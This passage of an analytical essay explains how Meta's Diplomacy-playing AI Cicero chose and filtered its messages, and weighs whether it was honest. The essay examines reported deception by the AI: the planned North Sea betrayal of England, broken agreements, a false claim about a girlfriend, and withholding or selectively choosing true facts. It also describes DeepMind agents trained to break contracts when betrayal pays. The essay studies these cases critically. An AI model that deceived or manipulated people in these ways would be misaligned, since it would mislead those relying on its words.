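The highest probability in both columns is 0.50, so an action needs at least 0.05 in each. Italy would gain little by leaving Venice, so piKL gives that action a probability of only 0.04 and it fails, even though it would be best for Cicero and is what a person playing Austria would most likely ask for. Attacking France and supporting Austria both pass. Cicero asks for support because that is worth 0.19 to it, compared with 0.16 if Italy attacks France.

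Small changes in the probabilities can change the proposal. If the imitation probability of the support order were 0.04, Cicero would encourage Italy to attack France, which Italy is likely to do anyway. If instead piKL's highest probability were 0.38, the threshold would fall to 0.038, and Cicero would ask Italy to leave Venice.

Italy's own interests don't appear in the value column and count only through the piKL probabilities. The rule selects the action that is best for Cicero among those the recipient might take, whether or not the recipient gains. Meta describes the plans that Cicero devises for itself and other players as "mutually beneficial", and many will be, since a player is more likely to accept a plan that helps them.

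The piKL test can allow a proposal that would leave a player much worse off. Suppose Italy has only two actions, which people choose equally often after such a conversation, and one would leave Italy worse off by 0.10, more than two-thirds of an average player's share of the score. With Cicero's six values of λ, piKL still gives the worse action a probability of about 12%, mostly because some of those values represent players who follow convention almost regardless of the loss. This is more than a tenth of the other action's 88%, so the worse action passes. In real games, people would rarely choose such a harmful action as often as the better one, so its anchor probability would be lower and would usually rule it out.

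The rule also doesn't depend on how much a request would change the recipient's behaviour. Once an action has passed both tests, only its value to Cicero matters, even if the request would make the action barely more likely. At this stage Cicero hasn't written any messages whose effects it could compare, so it is still a plan-wording speaker.

### Do intents improve the messages?

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the effect of intents by comparing three versions of the language model. The first received only the conversation, the second also received the board and recent orders, and the third, used in Cicero, received the intent as well. Expert players rated the messages each version generated in 126 situations from human games.

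| Experts' judgement | Conversation only | With the board | With the board and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the board | 62% | 84% | 87% |
| Consistent with the plan | 76% | 83% | 93% |
| High quality compared with an average human's message | 21% | 29% | 37% |

Adding the intent raised the number of messages consistent with the plan from 105 to 117, and the number of high-quality messages from 37 to 47. The difference in quality is small enough that much of it could be due to chance. Even without the intent, 83% of messages were consistent with the plan, probably because many ordinary messages, such as greetings and general questions, don't contradict any plan.

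Brown and colleagues report that the raters were two expert players who co-wrote the study. They didn't know which version had produced each message, but they had chosen the situations themselves because they found them interesting. They rated unfiltered messages, so the percentages don't describe the messages Cicero's opponents received.

Better messages didn't produce better results in simulated games. Against six imitators, a version without intents or filters scored 35.5%, compared with Cicero's 32.0%. Brown and colleagues attribute the higher score to the extra messages this version could send without filters. Against six copies of Cicero, it scored 14.5%, about the one-seventh share an average player would get.

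People might well react differently to messages that made no sense, but the team never tested this. A researcher writing as MetaAI_Official said people would probably have found a program that sent such messages frustrating, refused to work with it and quickly recognised it as an AI. The ratings show that intents made Cicero's messages fit its plans better, but nobody has measured how much this contributed to its score against people.

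### What intents can't express

Much of what people write in Diplomacy isn't about moves. Annotators for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* found no planned move in 4,412 of 8,878 passages from human games, or about half. One such passage is "Lemme think about your idea".

Cicero writes such things too, because its language model learned them from people, but the planner doesn't choose them. In the sample message from Turkey to Austria, Turkey asks for support and adds that it can't allow Italy in the Aegean Sea. The intent specifies only the request, and the language model supplies the reason. Brown and colleagues found that the model was poor at explaining the reasoning behind a complex set of orders.

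Open questions are a problem for a similar reason. An offer phrased as a question, like England's about Belgium, can be labelled with the orders that would follow if the answer were yes, but asking what Italy is planning doesn't suggest any particular orders. The planner therefore can't decide that Cicero should ask for information it needs. It can't plan a conditional threat either, because an intent can contain only one set of orders, and a threat would need one set for when the recipient agrees and another for when they refuse.

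An intent also covers only the sender's and the recipient's moves. If news of an Italian attack on France would make Cicero's request to Germany more persuasive, the planner cannot specify that the message should include it. The language model may mention the attack anyway, if people tended to do so in similar positions.

The planner doesn't control tone either. The researchers influenced the tone of a game's first message by adding sample messages written by expert players to the conversation given to the language model. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, people preferred the ones written with these samples 73% of the time.

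Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents that would specify a tone, the actions of third parties or which orders to discuss. They decided against them because such intents are harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose. Richer intents also make it more likely that the language model will receive a combination unlike anything in its training data.

Later evidence suggests that the missing elements matter, though less than talk about moves. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, had a language model mark eight negotiation tactics in human games from webDiplomacy. They compared how much players used each tactic with how many supply centres they gained that year. Discussing moves correlated most strongly with gains (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20), giving reasons and sharing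 information about other players (both 0.18), and reassurance (0.15). These correlations are weak, and they don't show that the messages caused the gains, since players who are doing well may write more.

A planner can also choose among ways of talking. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) treats conversation as a game in which a solver compares possible things to say. The paper tests this on scheduling meetings, trading fruit and debating. In all three, language models guided by a solver earned higher rewards and were harder to exploit than the same models without one.

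## How does Cicero check a message's effect before sending it?

Two of Cicero's filters check a draft by adding it to the conversation as if the recipient had already received it, then running Cicero's prediction models again. The intent correspondence filter discards a draft that lowers the predicted probability of Cicero's own planned action. The value-based filter discards a draft if the recipient would probably respond by acting in ways that reduce Cicero's score. Cicero's other filters detect faults in the text itself, such as nonsense or insults.

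The value-based filter gives the reaction model the actual draft as input, so Cicero does more than put a plan into words. It becomes a draft-comparing speaker, at least when the filter intervenes. Bakhtin and colleagues openly say that the filter is meant to influence the partner's policy to Cicero's benefit.

### Drafts that contradict the plan

The language model doesn't always follow the intent it receives. For example, it may draft a message telling England that the French fleet is staying in the Channel when the plan is to withdraw it to the North Atlantic. To catch such drafts, Cicero uses a model that predicts orders from the board and the conversation. Cicero computes the probability of its planned action with and without the draft added to the end of the conversation. If adding the draft lowers the probability by more than 0.005, Cicero discards the draft.

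Suppose the model gives the withdrawal a probability of 0.40 beforehand. A draft about staying in the Channel might lower this to 0.10, so it fails the check. A draft that offers to withdraw might raise it to 0.60, and a joke might leave it at 0.40, so both pass.

Bakhtin and colleagues set the threshold using 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero played against people. Only 20 of the messages contradicted their intents. The filter removed 13 of these (65%), but it also removed about 240 of the other messages (24%), so only about one in twenty discarded messages was a real contradiction. Among the messages that passed, the share of contradictions fell from 2.0% to about 0.9%. The team used the same 20 examples to choose the threshold and measure the result, so the 65% is a rough figure.

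False alarms do little harm because Cicero can write another draft. A Diplomacy expert reviewed messages from five games that Cicero played against itself and found that most of the discarded ones were poor dialogue or "generic waffle" rather than clear contradictions, and that the conversations were better without them. The expert found no case in which a discarded contradiction would have helped Cicero. In the league games against people, the filter removed about 19% of drafts.

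The filter checks only Cicero's part of the intent. A draft that requests the wrong move from England can pass as long as it doesn't make Cicero's own plan look less likely. The threshold may also be too coarse when Cicero has many units, because any single combination of orders can then be improbable. For example, a plan that starts with a probability of 0.004 can't fall by 0.005.

### Drafts that cost Cicero points

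A draft can match the plan and still be a mistake, because it may reveal an attack. Bakhtin and colleagues call this an information leak and compare it to announcing "rock" before a round of rock-paper-scissors.

To find such drafts, Cicero has the language model write eight messages for the same intent. It adds each one to the conversation in turn and computes new anchor policies for itself and the recipient. It then runs the pairwise piKL procedure again, which gives the recipient's predicted policy after reading that draft, π(b | m). The draft's score is

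V(m) = Σ π(b | m) · v(a\*, b),

where a\* is the action Cicero already plans to take and the sum runs over the recipient's possible actions. This is the general formula for the value of a message, with the sender's action held fixed.

Cicero holds its own action fixed because it will probably carry out the plan, but it doesn't assume that the recipient knows the plan. In the piKL calculation, England responds to a range of actions France might take, weighted partly by how likely the conversation makes them. If a draft reveals an attack, the attack gets more weight, defending becomes more valuable to England, and the draft's score falls. If England responded to a\* itself, every draft would score as if England already knew the plan, and leaking it would barely lower the score.

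Cicero acts on the scores only when they differ enough. The highest must exceed the lowest by at least 0.007, about a twentieth of an average player's share, or be at least 1.1 times the lowest. The ratio matters only when Cicero is doing badly, because if the lowest score is above 0.07, a ratio of 1.1 means a difference of more than 0.007. If the lowest score is 0.03, for example, a difference of 0.003 is enough.

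Bakhtin and colleagues chose these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. In the remaining cases the drafts have similar scores, and a ranking could reflect errors in the estimates. When the filter does apply, Cicero drops the three lowest-scoring drafts and picks one of the other five at random.

A random choice from all eight would pick one of the bottom three in 3/8 of cases. The filter therefore changes the message in roughly 15% × 3/8, or 6%, of cases, which would be about 300 of the 5,277 messages Cicero sent in its 40 league games.

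The calculation takes a lot of computation for such a rare correction. If each draft gets the usual 256 rounds of piKL, eight drafts need 2,048. In the league, where each negotiation lasted five minutes, Cicero took between 10 and 30 seconds to produce a message. It used a separate machine for its conversation with each player. To finish in time, it restarted the work only when the player it was writing to sent something new, so a score could be based on slightly outdated information about Cicero's other conversations.

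### Eight drafts to England

In the retreat-or-attack example, Cicero is playing France and expects a final share of 0.20 if England retreats and 0.12 if England attacks. If *p* is the predicted chance that England retreats after receiving a draft, the rule gives the draft a score of 0.12 + 0.08 × *p*. The drafts and numbers below are invented. All eight drafts serve a plan in which the French fleet withdraws and England leaves the Channel.

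| What the draft says | Chance England retreats | Value to Cicero | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a truce and names the French withdrawal | 0.86 | 0.189 | Kept |
| Makes the same offer and suggests attacking Russia | 0.84 | 0.187 | Kept |
| Proposes that both fleets leave the Channel | 0.80 | 0.184 | Kept |
| Suggests peace in general terms | 0.75 | 0.180 | Kept |
| Asks what England is planning | 0.62 | 0.170 | Kept |
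| Replies with a vague "sounds good" | 0.55 | 0.164 | Dropped |
| Complains about earlier attacks, then offers a truce | 0.41 | 0.153 | Dropped |
| Offers a truce and mentions that French armies are leaving the coast | 0.30 | 0.144 | Dropped |

The best and worst scores differ by 0.045, far more than the filter requires. In this position, a difference of about nine percentage points in the chance of a retreat would be enough to trigger it.

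Choosing at random from all eight drafts would give Cicero an average of 0.171. Cicero's rule raises this to 0.182, and always sending the top draft would give 0.189. If the predictions are right, the rule achieves about 60% of the possible improvement.

The last draft is as friendly and as true to the plan as the first, but it reveals to England that the French coast will be open. Sending it is also worse than sending nothing. In the original example, before any friendly exchange, England's chance of retreating was 0.40, which would be worth 0.152 to Cicero.

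The value-based filter only compares drafts with one another, so it would keep five of the eight even if all of them did harm. A separate model determines whether Cicero writes to a player at all, based on the board and the conversation but not the draft.

### Why Cicero doesn't send the top-scoring draft

Cicero's filtering rule is more cautious than "maximize value", which Meta's *Cicero AI negotiates, persuades and cooperates with people* lists among the aims of the filtering step. Bakhtin and colleagues say they wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much.

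Caution makes sense because the scores are only estimates. Suppose the top draft in the table thanks England for agreeing to leave the Channel, although England never agreed. The reaction model predicts a retreat with a probability of 0.86, but a real player would be puzzled or annoyed, and the true chance is 0.30. Always sending the top draft would then give Cicero 0.144, less than the 0.166 it would get with no filter, choosing at random from all eight. Cicero's rule, which drops the bottom three, would still help, giving 0.173.

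A draft can rank first because it is good or because its score is too high. A program that always sends the top draft will therefore often send overrated ones, and the problem grows as it compares more drafts. Under Cicero's rule, a high score can raise a draft's chance of being sent from 1/8 to at most 1/5, which limits the effect of any one inflated score.

Lewis and colleagues' bargaining program always sent its top-scoring message, and it gained much less against people than against a model. That fits the argument for caution, though they didn't try a milder rule for comparison. Bakhtin and colleagues also don't report a test comparing their rule of rejecting the worst drafts with sending the best one. If the reaction model is accurate, their rule does worse than sending the best draft each time it applies, by 0.007 in the example.

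### Words that cause an outcome and words that accompany it

People choose their words partly because of how the game is already going. It would have been simpler to train one network to predict a player's final score from the board and the conversation, then rate each draft by that prediction, but the prediction could reflect the situation that usually prompts such a message rather than the message's effect.

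Suppose England is friendly to France in half of all human games and hostile in the other half. A friendly England retreats 80% of the time and a hostile one 20%. French players write "great working with you" to nine out of ten friendly Englands but only one in ten hostile ones, and the phrase itself has no effect. England then retreats in 74% of the games with the phrase and 26% of those without it. A model trained on these games could easily treat the phrase as highly persuasive, even though England would still retreat only half the time if Cicero wrote it in every game.

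*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this mistake with a puzzle about two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on the expert's choices learns that the opened box contains the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random, takes its own choice as evidence and predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

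Their remedy is to treat the model's own outputs as *interventions*, which can change what happens next but give no information about hidden causes. If θ is the location of the prize and *a* is the box the model picks, this means

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ),

where "do" marks an action that the model chose itself without knowing θ. Applied to Diplomacy, a draft that Cicero wrote should affect its predictions of what England will think after reading it. It shouldn't affect Cicero's estimate of whether England was friendly all along.

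Cicero doesn't make this correction. Its anchor policy treats the added draft like any message a person might have sent. The designers instead limited the damage by assuming that "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs", as Bakhtin and colleagues put it. A draft can change only the anchor policies, because the value function never receives the text. Even if winning players tend to write cheerful messages, cheerfulness can raise a draft's score only by making a useful order by the recipient more likely.

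piKL then weighs that order against the recipient's interests. If a draft asks England to abandon London, the anchor policy may shift towards compliance, but complying would hurt England so much that the final prediction hardly changes. The same applies to an offer that is too good to be true.

This helps most when one move is worth more to the recipient than another. If retreating and attacking are worth the same to England in the example with the useless phrase, the response rule multiplies the probabilities of both moves by the same factor, so the predicted chance of a retreat stays at 0.74 with the phrase and 0.26 without it. If attacking is worth 0.04 more to England, the two predictions fall to 0.28 and 0.05 at a λ of 0.02, and the phrase's spurious effect shrinks from 48 percentage points to 23.

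Bakhtin and colleagues are not quite consistent about how fully Cicero's planning solves this problem. In their example, false thanks led an imitator to expect a convoy to Belgium, a weakness they say Cicero's planning "eliminates". But when describing the value-based filter, they say only that the causal assumption partly solves the problem, and the arithmetic supports this weaker claim.

The error is probably smaller in real games than in the example. Ortega and colleagues note that this kind of error shrinks when a model's observations reveal the hidden cause, and Cicero's anchor policy gets the whole conversation with England as input, which often shows how friendly England is. But the imitator in the Belgium case also had the conversation as input, and the false thanks still misled it.

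### When the two filters disagree

The value-based filter doesn't check whether a message is true. If Cicero plans to attack Edinburgh, a draft promising to stay away may get the highest score, because England would then leave the city undefended. The intent correspondence filter works against such a draft, because the promise makes the planned attack look less likely.

An honest announcement of the attack fits the plan, but it would prompt England to defend Edinburgh, so the value-based filter is likely to drop it. The drafts most likely to pass both filters don't mention Edinburgh. Together, the filters push Cicero towards saying nothing about its hostile plans, although it can still send a false promise if the intent correspondence filter misses it.

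In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Andrew Goff, an expert Diplomacy player on Cicero's team, doubted that leaks did any harm. As the team made Cicero more truthful, it became more likely to tell its victims that it was about to attack them. "It didn't matter!" Goff said, adding that Cicero performed better even when it announced its attacks.

Goff's first reason is that a player who hears the exact moves of an attack can't tell whether they are a bluff, so the information is of little use. A good reaction model would reflect this, so the drafts would get similar scores and the filter wouldn't apply. The second reason is that a player who is honest about attacking will be believed later when promising not to attack. The value-based filter can't account for this benefit because it comes on a later turn. Goff gives no figures, so it's hard to say how often the filter discarded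 an announcement that would have helped.

### One turn and one recipient

The filter accounts for how the board may develop, because v(a\*, b) estimates Cicero's share at the end of the game. But like the rest of Cicero's planning, it leaves out any effect the message has on what players do in later turns.

Suppose England asks for help that Cicero can't give. An honest refusal lowers the chance of a retreat from 0.75 to 0.55, which lowers Cicero's expected value by 0.016 this turn. But England might remember the honesty, and the resulting trust might add 0.030 two years later. The refusal would then be the better message, but the filter counts only the loss. Cicero can detect that England has become friendlier once it has happened, because its anchor policy takes earlier messages into account, but it can't predict the change when choosing a message.

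The score undervalues questions for a different reason. If Cicero asks whether England is staying in the Channel, the answer may help it choose better orders. But the score is calculated as if Cicero will carry out its present plan whatever the answer, so it leaves out the value of anything Cicero might learn.

The filter also accounts only for the message's effect on the recipient. According to the main article, Cicero recomputes the policies of all players after each draft, but the more detailed supplement describes this only for the recipient. In the pairwise calculation, the other five players can react to the pair's moves but not to the message.

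Real players pass on what they hear. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* lists sharing information about third parties as one of the main subjects of Diplomacy messages, and gives the example "Did Turkey talk to you?" If Cicero reassures England by saying that Cicero's armies are heading for Italy, England may warn Italy. The draft's score would account for England's relief but not for the preparations Italy makes after the warning.

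### What the experts preferred

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the value-based filter on 127 situations in which it would apply. Diplomacy experts compared messages the filter had kept with messages it had dropped. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. That would be about 79 choices to 48 if they had a preference in every situation, and fewer if there were ties. The team also tested situations picked by expert players but gives no figures for these.

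The experts judged the messages rather than their effects, so they may have preferred some for being clearer or more polite, whether or not those messages made England more likely to retreat. The comparison also overstates how much the filter changes Cicero's conversations, since a random choice from the eight drafts would pick one of the five acceptable ones most of the time.

The test also doesn't show whether the filter won Cicero any points. In their simulated games, Bakhtin and colleagues removed the nonsense filters, and also all the filters together with the intents, but they never removed the value-based filter alone. Simulations against imitators would have been a poor test anyway, because imitators respond mainly to the number of messages.

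Cicero's rule for choosing messages would allow a better test, because whenever the filter applies, Cicero picks at random from five drafts with different scores. Over many choices, researchers could check whether people did what Cicero wanted more often after the higher-scoring drafts. Because the drafts were chosen at random, a difference couldn't come from friendly players attracting friendlier messages. Bakhtin and colleagues report no such comparison.

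## Was Cicero honest?

Meta's researchers judged Cicero's honesty by whether its messages matched its plan when it sent them, while its critics looked at what happened to players who believed those messages. Cicero does well on the researchers' test and much worse on the critics', because its plan could change within minutes and nothing in its design made it warn players who were relying on the old plan.

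### The claim and the counterexamples

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, made a stronger claim in a tweet quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*. He wrote that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", because all its messages matched what it planned to do at the time, though "sometimes it changes its mind".

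Park, Goldstein and colleagues argued that Cicero was not honest in their 2023 survey *AI Deception*, which the journal *Patterns* published in 2024. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. This requires only a regular pattern of behaviour, so a system can meet the definition without having beliefs or goals of its own. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), takes its definition from research on signalling in animals, whose intentions are as hard to establish as an AI system's.

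Park and colleagues judge a promise by whether the speaker was honest when making it and whether the speaker then kept it. They searched the transcripts of Cicero's games and reported failures of both kinds.

Park and colleagues' main example comes from game 438141, in which Cicero played France against human players. Cicero first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if another power moved into those waters. Once England trusted this promise, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal with Germany before it made the alliance with England.

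In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep units out of a zone between them, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then stab Austria.

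In the last example, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes. When Cicero came back, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

### Meta's replies

The team had already answered the general charge before the survey appeared, in the Reddit question session of December 2022. One member, writing as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, the team's Diplomacy expert, added that it only ever "lied" by accident. He said the researchers could inspect its plans and saw that its messages matched them when it sent them, and that the plans changed later.

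AFP's *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024) reports that Meta did not contest the claim about Cicero's deceptions when the survey came out in *Patterns*. Meta called Cicero "purely a research project" whose models were trained only to play Diplomacy, and said it had no plans to use the research in its products. This reply does not settle what Cicero was planning when it wrote to England.

### Was the North Sea betrayal premeditated?

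Park and colleagues infer Cicero's plan from the order of its messages. This would be strong evidence for a human player, since someone who agrees on an attack and then reassures the victim almost certainly still has the attack in mind. But Cicero recalculated its plan after every message it sent or received, so its plan when it wrote to England may have differed from its plan a minute earlier.

*We need to talk about Cicero*, a later essay on the dispute, goes through the exchange message by message. Cicero asks Germany which of them should move to the North Sea, agrees to support England there, then tells Germany to move in and remarks that "England thinks I'm supporting him". The essay accepts that Cicero could technically have changed its plan between these messages, but calls that reading absurd. It argues that what counts is whether the messages and moves together look deceptive and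 harm another player.

That is a reasonable standard for deception, and it is close to Park and colleagues' own definition. Meeting it doesn't establish premeditation, which is a claim about what Cicero had planned. The promise to England can also be explained without a scheme or a change of mind. It was conditional, and an intent can't contain a condition, so the language model must have supplied the "if" from its training on human messages. The promise could have contradicted the plan from the start and still passed the intent correspondence filter. Bakhtin and colleagues admit that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

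The value-based filter makes the charge harder to dismiss. If Cicero already planned to join the attack, a draft that reassured England would score well, because England would be less likely to defend. Choosing that draft would be a kind of scheme, though one limited to a single turn and to the choice among drafts. A record of Cicero's intents at each message would show whether it already planned the attack when it reassured England. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* collected such records, but for other games.

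Park and colleagues' description "premeditated" remains an inference until someone checks the plans in game 438141, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats it as an established fact. Park and colleagues also call Cicero an "expert liar", which fits poorly with later games. Human players deceived more than Cicero did in those games, according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024).

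But Meta's defence does little to excuse Cicero's treatment of England. Even if Cicero meant its promise and later dropped it, its remark to Germany shows that it used England's continued belief in the promise to coordinate the attack.

### Four ways to mislead

The two sides misunderstand each other partly because "dishonest" covers several kinds of behaviour. In the table, France writes to England about the English Channel.

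| Behaviour | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | States something that contradicts what it plans or knows | France plans to enter the Channel and writes that it won't |
| Breaking a commitment | Makes a promise and later acts against it | France promises to stay out and means it, then enters after Germany offers help |
| Withholding | Leaves out something the listener would want to know | France plans to enter and writes only about Russia |
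| Misleading by selection | Picks true statements for the impression they give | France mentions the army it is sending to Italy, so that England will think the Channel is safe |

In the tweet, Lewis denies only that Cicero lies deliberately. Park and colleagues' two-part test covers lying and broken commitments, but a player can pass it while withholding information or choosing which true statements to make.

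### How a promise lapses

Broken commitments come mainly from the way Cicero recalculates its plan. The main thing that holds it to its word is the small penalty on actions that don't fit its conversations. Let *k* be the action that keeps a promise and *b* the action that breaks it. Cicero breaks the promise when

Q(b) − Q(k) > 0.003 · log(τ(k)/τ(b)).

Suppose people in Cicero's position would keep the promise a hundred times as often as they would break it. The right-hand side is then 0.003 × 4.6, or about 0.014, roughly a tenth of an average player's share of the score. Any larger gain is enough for Cicero to break its word.

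Cicero could break a promise within a single turn. Suppose peace with England is worth 0.170 to Cicero and an attack is worth 0.165, so Cicero plans for peace and promises it. Germany then offers to support an attack, which raises the attack's value to 0.190. Attacking is now worth 0.020 more than peace, so Cicero switches. Germany's offer also makes an attack more typical of what a person would do next, which reduces the penalty for choosing a move that a person would be unlikely to make. Cicero doesn't count the trust it will lose in later turns.

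England is unlikely to hear about the switch. Brown and colleagues explain that the model deciding when Cicero writes, and to whom, doesn't receive Cicero's intents. They added two rules to make Cicero write more often, one for the first two years of the game and one for turns when its first plan has it and another player helping each other or attacking the same opponent. Neither rule makes Cicero write because it has dropped a promise. If Cicero writes to England for another reason, the value-based filter tends to remove drafts that reveal the attack.

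*We need to talk about Cicero* compares this with two people looking for a flat together. In one version, one of them signs for another flat and lets the other go on believing they will share. In the second, they sign together, but a week later one gets a dream job in another town and backs out. Most people would call only the first a deception. The essay adds that someone who gets the job offer should say so at once, and that keeping quiet for weeks is different. Even on Meta's account, Cicero behaved like the person who keeps quiet.

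### Silence and selection

Brown and colleagues designed Cicero to withhold some information, using the value-based filter. They write that good communication in Diplomacy "exercises discretion about the information revealed". Goff told Vice that Cicero learned not to volunteer information without a reason, but would usually answer a specific question honestly. A player could therefore sometimes learn of a planned attack by asking, but only one who already suspected it would have reason to ask.

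The filter also misleads by selection, because it compares drafts by what the recipient will do after reading them. Cicero's choice of what to request can have a similar effect without the filter. In *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, the writer Gwern argues that a system made of honest parts can still be deceptive as a whole. Cicero might be truthful in every exchange and still betray players who move into positions where betraying them benefits Cicero.

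Suppose Cicero, as France, asks England to send its fleets against Russia. Cicero plans no attack on England this turn, so it can truthfully say that it will leave England alone. But its value function scores positions higher when a neighbour's coast is open, so Cicero prefers this request to one that would keep the English fleets at home. On the next turn, the coast is open and attacking England is the best move. Cicero told no lies and didn't plan the betrayal, but it chose the request partly because of what the resulting position would allow. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* finds this idea plausible but leaves open how far Cicero behaved this way.

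### The girlfriend on the phone

Some of Cicero's false statements served no plan. Brown and colleagues found that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life, other games and problems with the website. People often chat about these subjects during games, but Cicero's input contained no facts about them. The team blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet", but this did not stop Cicero from mentioning a girlfriend.

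Park and colleagues call that reply a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. The reply was false, but Cicero's planner only chooses orders, so it could not have selected the claim about a girlfriend for its usefulness. The simpler explanation is that the model wrote what a person would write after ten minutes away.

Cicero's language model also explained moves without any record of why the planner had chosen them. When it told Russia why Cicero had attacked, it had the board, the conversation and a set of orders to work from. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* describes a game in which Cicero, as Turkey, said it was moving a fleet into the Black Sea to support another player's move into Romania. But Cicero was already supporting that move from Bulgaria, and the fleet was more likely there to threaten the other player.

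Brown and colleagues were responsible for players' belief that Cicero was a person. The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but the researchers didn't tell players which games included an AI until the study was over. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they expected players to treat a known AI differently. In an earlier experiment without conversation, some players had tried to identify the AI so that they could attack it. A language model trained to write like a human player will make false claims about itself in a game where everyone thinks it is human, unless something prevents it.

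### Honesty as a tactic

Cicero's designers gave practical reasons for making it honest. Meta AI titled one of its videos "Using honesty as a tactic", and Goff told Vice that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie. Adam Lerer, another member of the team, wrote that they had abandoned deception partly because Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would hurt it later. This reason would be weaker for a program that could judge the harm well, since it could choose to lie only when lying would help it.

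*More Victories, Less Cooperation* attributes Cicero's wins to strategy rather than communication, so Cicero could have won with a poor mix of honesty and deception. Its success therefore doesn't show that it had found roughly the best mix, although *We need to talk about Cicero* argues that it does.

### Agents that made and broke agreements

Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind studied what makes it worthwhile for a program to keep its word. Their agents made agreements, called contracts, in a formal language, so their promises were unambiguous. A contract limits what each player may do next turn. In one version of the experiment, the only contract was peace, which barred two players from attacking each other's provinces and supply centres. In the other, a contract fixed every order that both players would give. Each agent could propose one contract to each of the others, and two agents had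 a deal only if both chose the same one.

To judge a contract, an agent simulated the next turn with and without it. If R is the set of actions that the contract allows, the agent assumed that a player bound by it would choose action *a* in R with probability

π(a) / Σ π(a′),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ in R, and would never choose anything outside R. The agents then looked for deals close to the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over having no deal. A contract that gains one player 0.05 and the other 0.01 has a product of 0.0005. One that gains each of them 0.03 has a product of 0.0009, so it wins. Cicero's rule for requests would favour the 0.05 for itself, as long as the other player was likely enough to agree.

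When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't. When peace was the only contract available, they won up to 1.56 times as often.

The researchers then let some agents break their agreements. A *conditional deviator* made deals like the others, but before moving it simulated the turn, assuming its partner would keep the deal, and chose the moves that were best for itself. It used the agreement as a reaction model, since a promised move is easy to predict. These agents won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

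Two defences reduced this advantage. Some agents refused to negotiate with a deviator for the rest of the game. Others, called *sanctioning agents*, retaliated. After a betrayal by player *j*, sanctioning agent *i* chose moves to maximise Vᵢ − Vⱼ, its own chance of winning minus the deviator's. When most players were sanctioning agents, they won much more often than the deviators.

Kramár and colleagues next trained a deviator to choose when to betray six sanctioning agents. It kept every agreement until the immediate gain from a betrayal was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. The best version kept 99.8% of its contracts when peace was the only contract, and 99.7% when contracts fixed every order. It still won more often than the sanctioning agents, by 1.7% in the first case and 1.0% in the second.

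The threat of punishment made this agent almost entirely truthful, but its few betrayals were well timed. With peace contracts, it typically broke its word around turn 82 of a game that lasted about 101 turns, and it won 53.1% of the games in which it did so. Part of that success must come from waiting until it was already strong. Even so, an agent's record of keeping 99.8% of its promises is weak evidence that it will keep the next one when a betrayal would decide the game.

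Punishing a deviator also takes effort that an agent could put into winning, so agents that keep learning may stop doing it. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games against the same opponents could help. Cicero's opponents, however, could not recognise an account that had betrayed them before, because the league hid players' usernames during games.

### Choosing among true statements

Sanctions work in these experiments because players can see that a contract has been broken as soon as the orders are revealed. These sanctions don't apply to a player who misleads others by choosing which true things to tell them, because that player hasn't broken a promise.

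A speaker who never lies but plans its messages will send the true message *m* with the highest V(m). Forbidding lies leaves the speaker fewer messages to choose from, but doesn't change what it is trying to achieve. Cicero follows a looser version of this rule, since it drops only the worst drafts and doesn't check that the rest are true.

An example with invented numbers shows how much true statements can mislead. Suppose England thinks the odds of a French attack next turn are 1 to 1, a 50% chance. France could truthfully mention four facts. Its fleet has left the Channel and its armies are marching on Italy, and each of these facts halves the odds of an attack. Germany has offered France help against England and France is about to build a new fleet at Brest, and each of these doubles the odds. If England learns all four facts, the chance of an attack stays at 50%. If France mentions only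 the first two, the odds fall to 1 to 4, a 20% chance, and England leaves its coast undefended.

England could protect itself if it knew how France chose which facts to mention. If France always has two reassuring facts to offer and never mentions any others, England learns nothing from hearing them and should stay at 50%. To work this out, England needs to know what France's choice of words is meant to achieve. Noam Brown, writing as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero "always tries to maximize its own score", with a penalty for playing unlike a human.

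Selection of this kind doesn't always hurt the listener. If both countries would gain from a truce, the same two facts might persuade England to accept one, and England would be better off. The sentences are identical in both cases, so England can't tell helpful selection from harmful selection by checking whether each sentence is true. Park and colleagues could find broken promises from a transcript, but to find misleading selection they would also have needed the drafts that Cicero discarded and the scores it gave them.

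## Do later language-model players predict reactions to their messages?

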